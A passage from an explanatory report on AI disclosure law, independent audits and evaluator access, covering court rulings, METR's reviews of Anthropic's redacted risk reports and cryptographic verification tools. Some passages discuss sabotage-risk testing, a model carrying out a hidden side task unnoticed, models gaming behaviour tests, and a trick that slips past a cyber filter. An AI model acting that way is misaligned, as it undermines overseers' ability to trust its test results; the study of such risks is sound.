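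The court concluded that the reports would reveal a company's opinions on politically charged questions, even if the company only described policies it already had. The information was not commercial just because users might want it. Otherwise, the court reasoned, a state could force a company to disclose its managers' political affiliations because some customers might care. California did not argue that the reporting duty could pass the strictest test.

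The ruling did not cover the duty to publish terms of service, which X, the company that sued, had not challenged on appeal. The court also left open whether a state can make companies describe how they enforce those terms, as long as it doesn't ask about particular controversial subjects.

In March 2026, a federal judge distinguished AB 2013 from such laws and refused to block it while xAI's case continues. The judge thought the law probably concerned commercial speech, because a summary of training data helps consumers choose between products. Someone looking for medical answers, for example, might want to know whether a model was trained on medical data. The legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy quotes the ruling at length in *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026).

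The judge applied the middle test and found "a distinct possibility", but not a likelihood, that xAI would eventually win. xAI could still show that the summaries are of little use to consumers, or that California demanded more than it needed. The company weakened its case by relying on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026).

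xAI appealed, and asked the Ninth Circuit on 18 November 2026 to reverse the decision. The court had not published a ruling by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* The company, whose current name is SpaceXAI, wants the strictest test. California wants the most lenient and calls the required information "classic commercial speech", as MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026) reports.

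A broad victory for xAI could endanger SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which signed a brief opposing xAI, told Transformer that the company's chance of winning was "probably pretty low". But even the middle test would give companies a stronger basis for lawsuits that could delay new rules.

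The Oregon drug case supports California's position. In *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi* (2025), the Ninth Circuit held that economic information companies are required to disclose about specific drugs on the market is commercial speech. The appeal judges in xAI's case will probably have to follow that decision unless the Supreme Court changes it. The drug companies have asked the Supreme Court to reconsider this point too, according to SCOTUSblog's *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. O'Day* (2026), so a drug-pricing case could settle much of the law on AI disclosure.

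### Safety policies and facts

Under these rulings, a state can more easily defend a requirement to disclose facts about a product than one to disclose a company's opinions. An attack success rate, together with the number of tries, is a fact that customers can use to compare models. A safety framework contains facts about what a provider does, but also judgments about which risks are serious and how much protection is enough. In *X Corp.*, the Ninth Circuit said that a company's existing policies may be commercial speech, but it distinguished them from the company's opinions about those policies and its reasons for them.

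SB 53 does require companies to give some reasons, such as the justification for a major change to a framework. A company could also object that the law forces it to take a position on whether AI might cause a catastrophe. That argument seems weaker than X's, because SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by concrete harms and requires the company to explain how it manages its own technology, rather than give its views on other people's political speech. The state also has a much stronger interest in preventing mass deaths than in informing users about content moderation.

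If a company uses a model only internally, no customer can buy it, so a state can't easily justify a duty to report on it as a way to inform consumers. The state would probably have to rely more on the danger to the public.

The table roughly assesses how well each objection might work in an American court. No court has yet ruled on most of these examples.

| Required disclosure | Property objection | Free-speech objection |
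|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate of a public model | Weak | Weak |
| A serious incident involving a public model | Weak if the report can omit technical secrets | Weak |
| Detailed design of a safeguard | Strong if the law had promised secrecy | Probably weak |
| Existing safety framework | Weak if the provider can redact trade secrets | Uncertain |
| Reasons for weakening the framework | Usually weak | Stronger than for the framework itself |
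| Use of an unreleased model inside the company | Depends on the technical detail | Uncertain |
| Opinion on whether AI threatens humanity | Weak | Strong |

Legislators can reduce the legal risk by requiring narrower disclosures. The judges in *X Corp.* suggested that a social media company might be required to disclose whether it moderates a category of content without defining the category, or to publish a sample of removed posts without explaining each removal, though they did not promise that either duty would survive a challenge. A comparable AI law could require a provider to disclose whether it had set a maximum attack success rate before testing, what the limit was, and the test results. The provider would not have to explain why it considered the limit safe, and readers could judge whether it was.

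## How can claims be checked when the evidence stays confidential?

If a provider publishes an attack success rate but not the attacks, readers have to trust its scoring and its choice of tests. An outside auditor can examine the confidential records and publish an opinion, as happens with company finances. How reliable that opinion is depends on what the auditor could see and who had final approval of the published text.

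### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues proposed in January 2026 that auditors examine a whole company rather than one model at a time. A model can cause harm before its release, and the weakness may lie in the company's computers or its decision-making. Auditors would study training processes, governance records and how the company allocates its computing power, and would interview staff. They would check the company's claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice.

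The proposal grades audits on a scale of AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At higher levels, the auditor relies less on what the company chooses to say.

| Level | What it adds | Feasible now? |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | An outside check of a particular system, based largely on information from the company | Yes, this is the best current practice |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a broader look at risks across the company | A near-term goal |
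| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions, and coverage of all the relevant systems, processes and risks | No |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | No |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 for the companies closest to the state of the art. They want philanthropists, governments and AI companies to fund the research needed to make the two highest levels possible. Until then, auditors can catch honest mistakes and careless claims, but a company determined to deceive them could probably succeed.

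Audits also go out of date, sometimes within days. Under the proposal, auditors would state the conditions each conclusion depends on, and the conclusion would lapse when those conditions changed. They would examine slow-changing subjects such as safety culture periodically, return after a major release or serious incident, and use software to monitor settings that change often. A yearly audit could easily have overlooked the missing biological-weapons filters on Anthropic's contractor platforms. Automated monitoring would have been more likely to detect the problem, but only if someone had included those platforms.

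To protect auditors' independence, Brundage and colleagues would make them disclose financial ties to the company they audit. Standard contract terms would stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor, and people would have to wait before moving between auditing and the AI industry. The company could correct factual errors in a draft but not influence its conclusions. The proposal also includes a body that would supervise auditors and could withdraw a bad auditor's accreditation. It would be modelled on the PCAOB, which oversees the accounting firms that audit American public companies.

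The proposal does not settle who should pay for audits, but calls for urgent work on alternatives to payment by the audited company. Several contributors work for organisations that assess AI companies, including METR, so they could gain from a growing market for audits, although the proposed safeguards would also restrict those organisations. Who pays has become a pressing question because six companies have promised the White House that they will hire outside auditors by the end of December, and Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028.

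### Who controls the published text

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that outside evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later OpenAI agreed that evaluators should have "editorial independence", Reuters reported. Both companies also said they would welcome evaluators who worked inside the company with an employee's level of access.

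The AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition that includes METR and an institute founded by Miles Brundage, replied on 18 September with an open letter setting out its conditions. Dozens of people signed it, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. According to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026), the coalition asked for evaluators to have the same access to systems, data, tools and offices as the company's own assessors have. It also asked that evaluators be able to reach the board, publish their results and work without fear of retaliation, and that each company bring in several evaluators with different specialities and points of view.

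On the same day, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as an "embedded" evaluator, one that works inside the company. Anthropic argues in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that embedded evaluators can observe a model during training, follow decisions about it and talk to the staff involved. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will attack models, test their safeguards and assess whether the models behave as intended. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years.

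Anthropic will pay for the evaluation directly, although it says pooled or government funding would be better. Neither exists yet. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Accenture is large enough to survive losing one client, but it has business reasons to stay on good terms with Anthropic, which is both its client and its supplier. A month later, Anthropic wrote that evaluators should not be financially or operationally dependent on the company they evaluate.

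A government institute would avoid the payment problem, but a company can decline to cooperate with one. Semafor reported that Anthropic did so with the UK AI Security Institute. As long as providers choose their evaluators, a favourable report from one evaluator doesn't show what another might have found. Using several evaluators, as the letter demands, would reduce this problem, particularly if the company did not pick them all.

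Citing two people familiar with the talks, Reuters reported on 13 October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Both companies still wanted strict control on 5 October, but by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on, according to Stan's (2026) summary, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*. Ideas for keeping embedded evaluators from taking secrets to rivals included having company employees watch them and barring them from working inside two companies at once.

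Both measures have drawbacks. Staff may speak less frankly to an evaluator when a colleague is watching. A ban on working at two companies would further limit the supply of experts and make it harder for one person to compare the companies' safeguards. METR (2026) describes a milder measure it uses, a system of six confidentiality levels. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved may know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename.

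Anthropic told Reuters that the report did not describe all its work with evaluators. It said that evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods and decided what to publish, but that it kept the right to review and approve reports by new firms while they learned how its models work. That exception is hard to reconcile with Amodei's promise. A new evaluator may make more mistakes, but Anthropic could point these out without the power to block publication.

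OpenAI said it did not want to approve whole reports. It usually removes confidential details and lets evaluators say when it has made large cuts. But a small cut can matter just as much, since a single figure may determine whether a safeguard is good enough. Readers therefore need to know whether a cut of any size affects the conclusion.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published two days after the Reuters report, announced that the company had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot use a veto to silence it. Anthropic can still require METR to redact some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), so readers may not see all the evidence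 behind METR's conclusions.

On 20 October METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which examines one part of the company's August report. Under the older, stricter terms, Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions. METR was not a new firm, so Anthropic's reply to Reuters seems to have described its practice rather than what its contracts allowed. The EU's code of practice, by contrast, lets evaluators decide whether to publish their findings.

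### Verdicts with or without the evidence

An evaluator's verdict would still be useful if none of the evidence were published. Investors rely on an accountant's opinion without reading the company's invoices, and Brundage and colleagues point out that companies routinely show secrets to financial auditors, possible buyers and penetration testers. A provider may let an auditor see much more if it knows the details will stay private. The full report can still go to the board, executives and in some cases a regulator, who can act on the unpublished details.

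Cotra, whose essay gives her own views rather than METR's, argues that there are no agreed rules for checking claims about the risk that humans lose control of AI, as there are for checking a company's books. Nobody has a settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to undermine human control. A model may score well on tests of its behaviour only because it was trained to do well on such tests. Companies' public claims about this risk are also too vague for anyone to prove or disprove, so an auditor who "verified" them would mostly be reporting a personal judgment.

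Cotra therefore wants evaluators to produce new evidence, much as scientists do, and to publish as much of it as they can. Competitors could then copy safety methods that work. Today they learn about each other's methods mainly from public documents, because sharing details privately is socially and legally difficult. Scientists outside the companies, who have less to gain from rapid progress than employees do, could help write standards. Publishing the evidence would also expose weak evaluators, making it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one.

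Readers would still have to trust that the evaluator was not lying, but they could read the evidence and disagree with its judgment on hard scientific questions. Cotra accepts that redactions and limited staff time make complete openness impossible.

A verdict published without its reasons can hide weak evidence, as one of METR's reviews shows. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research and development. METR (2026) agreed with that conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR criticised the survey's wording and small sample, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

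If METR had relied only on the evidence in the report, it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic. It agreed because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests. An audit report that said only "we agree that the risk is very low" would have been accurate, but readers might have assumed that Anthropic's survey supported that conclusion.

An auditor's verdict is enough on its own when a claim has a clear test. If a provider says that nobody can open the weights without a second employee's approval, an auditor can test this by trying, and readers lose little by not seeing the logs. The claim that "the risk is very low" has no such test, and careful experts may disagree about it after seeing the same evidence. Audits of security controls can therefore keep most of their evidence private, while reviews of severe risks need to publish much more. Brundage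 and colleagues partly address this need by asking for every report to include the auditor's reasoning.

### Redactions in practice

METR began reviewing Anthropic's redactions in October 2025, starting with a report on the risk that Claude Opus 4 or 4.1 would sabotage the work of people who relied on it. METR read both the full text and the redacted version. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) considers what kind of information was missing, whether the stated reasons for the cuts were sound, whether the cuts struck a fair balance with the public interest, and whether they affected any of METR's disagreements with Anthropic.

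The cuts were fairly small and covered technical details such as how Anthropic filtered its training data. Anthropic marked each cut where it occurred, and METR confirmed that it had, so readers had some assurance that the rest of the text was intact. METR thought the cuts were justified on balance.

It did ask Anthropic to summarise some of the missing evidence on how much more capable Opus 4 was than an earlier model. Anthropic then disclosed that it had given METR an estimate of the increase in effective computing power, a measure that also accounts for better training methods. The public still did not see the estimate, but learned what kind of evidence had helped persuade METR.

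In March 2026 METR reviewed a similar report on Opus 4.6, which had five redactions. Anthropic attributed four of them to intellectual property, but METR found that one of the four contained commercially sensitive information and no intellectual property. Anthropic labelled the fifth "public safety", and METR would have added operational security as a reason. METR thought Anthropic could have published part of one redacted passage with little downside. The redacted text had little influence on METR's conclusions, according to its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026).

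METR did not judge whether Anthropic's report should have included other facts that the company had shared only in private correspondence, though some were relevant. Anthropic had published the results of a test of whether the model could carry out a suspicious side task without attracting attention. It told METR privately that the test had methodological problems and that the model probably did worse than reported. It also told METR that an automated scan of the model's training tasks had failed to run on 4% of them. METR published both facts. A review of the marked cuts alone would have missed them because Anthropic had never included them in the report.

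METR has also made statements about redactions for other companies. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that no company withheld anything else important to the report's conclusions, except where noted.

#### The hidden evidence on faster research

Anthropic made much heavier redactions in November 2026, when METR published its assessment of how far AI was speeding up the company's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could share its main conclusions, state which findings depended on missing evidence, and list important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to hide.

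*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that between 12 August and 29 October, METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and internal training figures, and interviewed researchers. Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025, though a figure of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. METR's main analysis of benchmark scores gave about 1.9, but other assumptions gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of them fitted the data about equally well. The team's judgment therefore rested partly on evidence that readers cannot see.

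The access revealed a gap between what Anthropic told the public and what it had written privately. In its public August risk report, the company said AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated from one of the private indicators that research had sped up by a factor of 1.97. The public wording was consistent with that figure, but it would have been equally consistent with a speedup of only 1.2.

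METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. It agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Anthropic said it made the cuts because the details could help other developers speed up. Its responsible scaling officer, Sam McCandlish, acknowledged that the cuts made METR's work harder to check. Anthropic's concern is serious, because evidence about what makes AI research faster can also show a rival how to do it. But METR recorded this reason without endorsing it, whereas in 2025 it had said that it found the redactions justified. It also warned that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

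### One withheld result

Providers and evaluators can combine several tools to support a claim without publishing everything behind it. Each leaves something to trust.

| Tool | What it can show | What readers still have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Redaction marked with a reason | Where the provider has cut something, and why it says it did | The reason, and that there are no unmarked cuts |
| Evaluator who reads the full text | Whether an outsider thinks the cut affects the conclusion | The evaluator's skill and independence, and the accuracy of the full text |
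| Supervised reading of the records | Whether the records support the provider's summary | That the provider supplied all the records |
| Delayed release | The missing details, after an agreed date | The provider's word until then |
| Digital fingerprint | That a file has not changed since the provider published the fingerprint | That the file was accurate in the first place |
| Cryptographic proof of a test | That a particular model got the stated score on a particular test | That the test is a good one and the model is the one on sale |

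Suppose a provider attacks its cyber filter with 500 disguised requests and 40 get through. Of those, 36 use the same trick, which the provider cannot yet block. A draft of the system card reports that 8% of the requests got through, describes the trick and concludes that the filter is highly effective. Before publication, the provider deletes the 8% figure and the description of the trick but keeps the conclusion.

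If the provider marks where it cut a result from the card, it might write "test result removed because it would reveal an unfixed weakness". Readers then know that the filter has a weakness and that the provider's conclusion rests on a result they can't see, but not whether the filter let through 1% of the attacks or 50%.

An evaluator who reads the full draft can see that the reason for redaction applies to the trick but not to the 8% rate, because knowing the rate does not help anyone attack. The provider might then restore the figure. If it refuses, the evaluator can tell readers that the missing figure makes "highly effective" doubtful, if the contract allows it. This is why METR's right to say whether its findings depend on redacted information is valuable.

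The evaluator has so far taken the 8% on trust. To check it, a specialist could read the transcripts at the provider's office under a strict confidentiality agreement, without taking copies. Brundage and colleagues suggest limiting the most sensitive material to a few members of the audit team in this way. Suppose the provider had wrongly scored 23 successful attacks as failures, so the true rate was 12.6%. A specialist who picked 50 of the 460 supposed failures at random would have about a 93% chance of finding at least one error. The specialist needs to choose the sample because the provider could otherwise pick 50 transcripts it knew were scored correctly.

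For material too sensitive to show even on these terms, Brundage and colleagues suggest that an AI model could analyse or summarise it for the auditor. The auditor would have to trust that model as well. METR's investigators worried about this when they used an OpenAI model to read the transcripts from the Hugging Face attack.

The provider could also promise to publish the description of the trick once a fix is ready, or on 1 March at the latest. Outsiders could then try the trick to see whether the fix works. Until then, customers have to rely on the evaluator's opinion, which is a good reason to keep the delay short.

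A delay also gives the provider time to alter the records. To show that it hasn't, the provider can put the transcripts and scores in a file and publish the file's fingerprint on the day of the test. The fingerprint is a short string of characters that a standard program called a cryptographic hash function calculates from the file. Changing a single letter in the file would produce a different fingerprint, and in practice nobody can work back from the fingerprint to a long, unpredictable file. But if the file contained only a success rate, an outsider could try every percentage until the fingerprint matched. The provider can prevent this by adding a long random number to the file.

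In March, anyone can calculate the fingerprint of the released file and compare it with the original fingerprint. A match shows that the file has not changed since the original fingerprint was made, but not that the provider ran the test, because the provider could have fingerprinted a file of invented transcripts.

A zero-knowledge proof could fill that gap by showing mathematically that a calculation gave a certain result without revealing its inputs. The provider would publish fingerprints of the model, the filter and the 500 requests, and a proof that the model and filter let 40 of those requests through according to a stated scoring program. Outsiders could check the proof without seeing the weights or the requests. But producing such a proof takes far more computing power than running the test, which is a serious obstacle for a frontier model. The proof also cannot show that the scoring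 program recognises a harmful answer, or that customers are using the same model and filter.

Even a perfect proof covers only the test the provider chose to report. If the true success rate of attacks is 8% and the provider runs five tests, each with 500 new requests of the same kind, the lowest of the five results will be about 6.6% on average. The gap between the reported and true rates could be much larger if each test used a different trick and the provider reported only the test its filter handled best.

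Providers could make this kind of selective reporting harder by registering every test before they run it, as medical researchers do with clinical trials, and later accounting for each one. They could keep the test plan secret by publishing only a cryptographic hash of it. A provider could still run an unregistered test, but an auditor with access to its computing records might find traces of it, or an employee who helped run it might report it.
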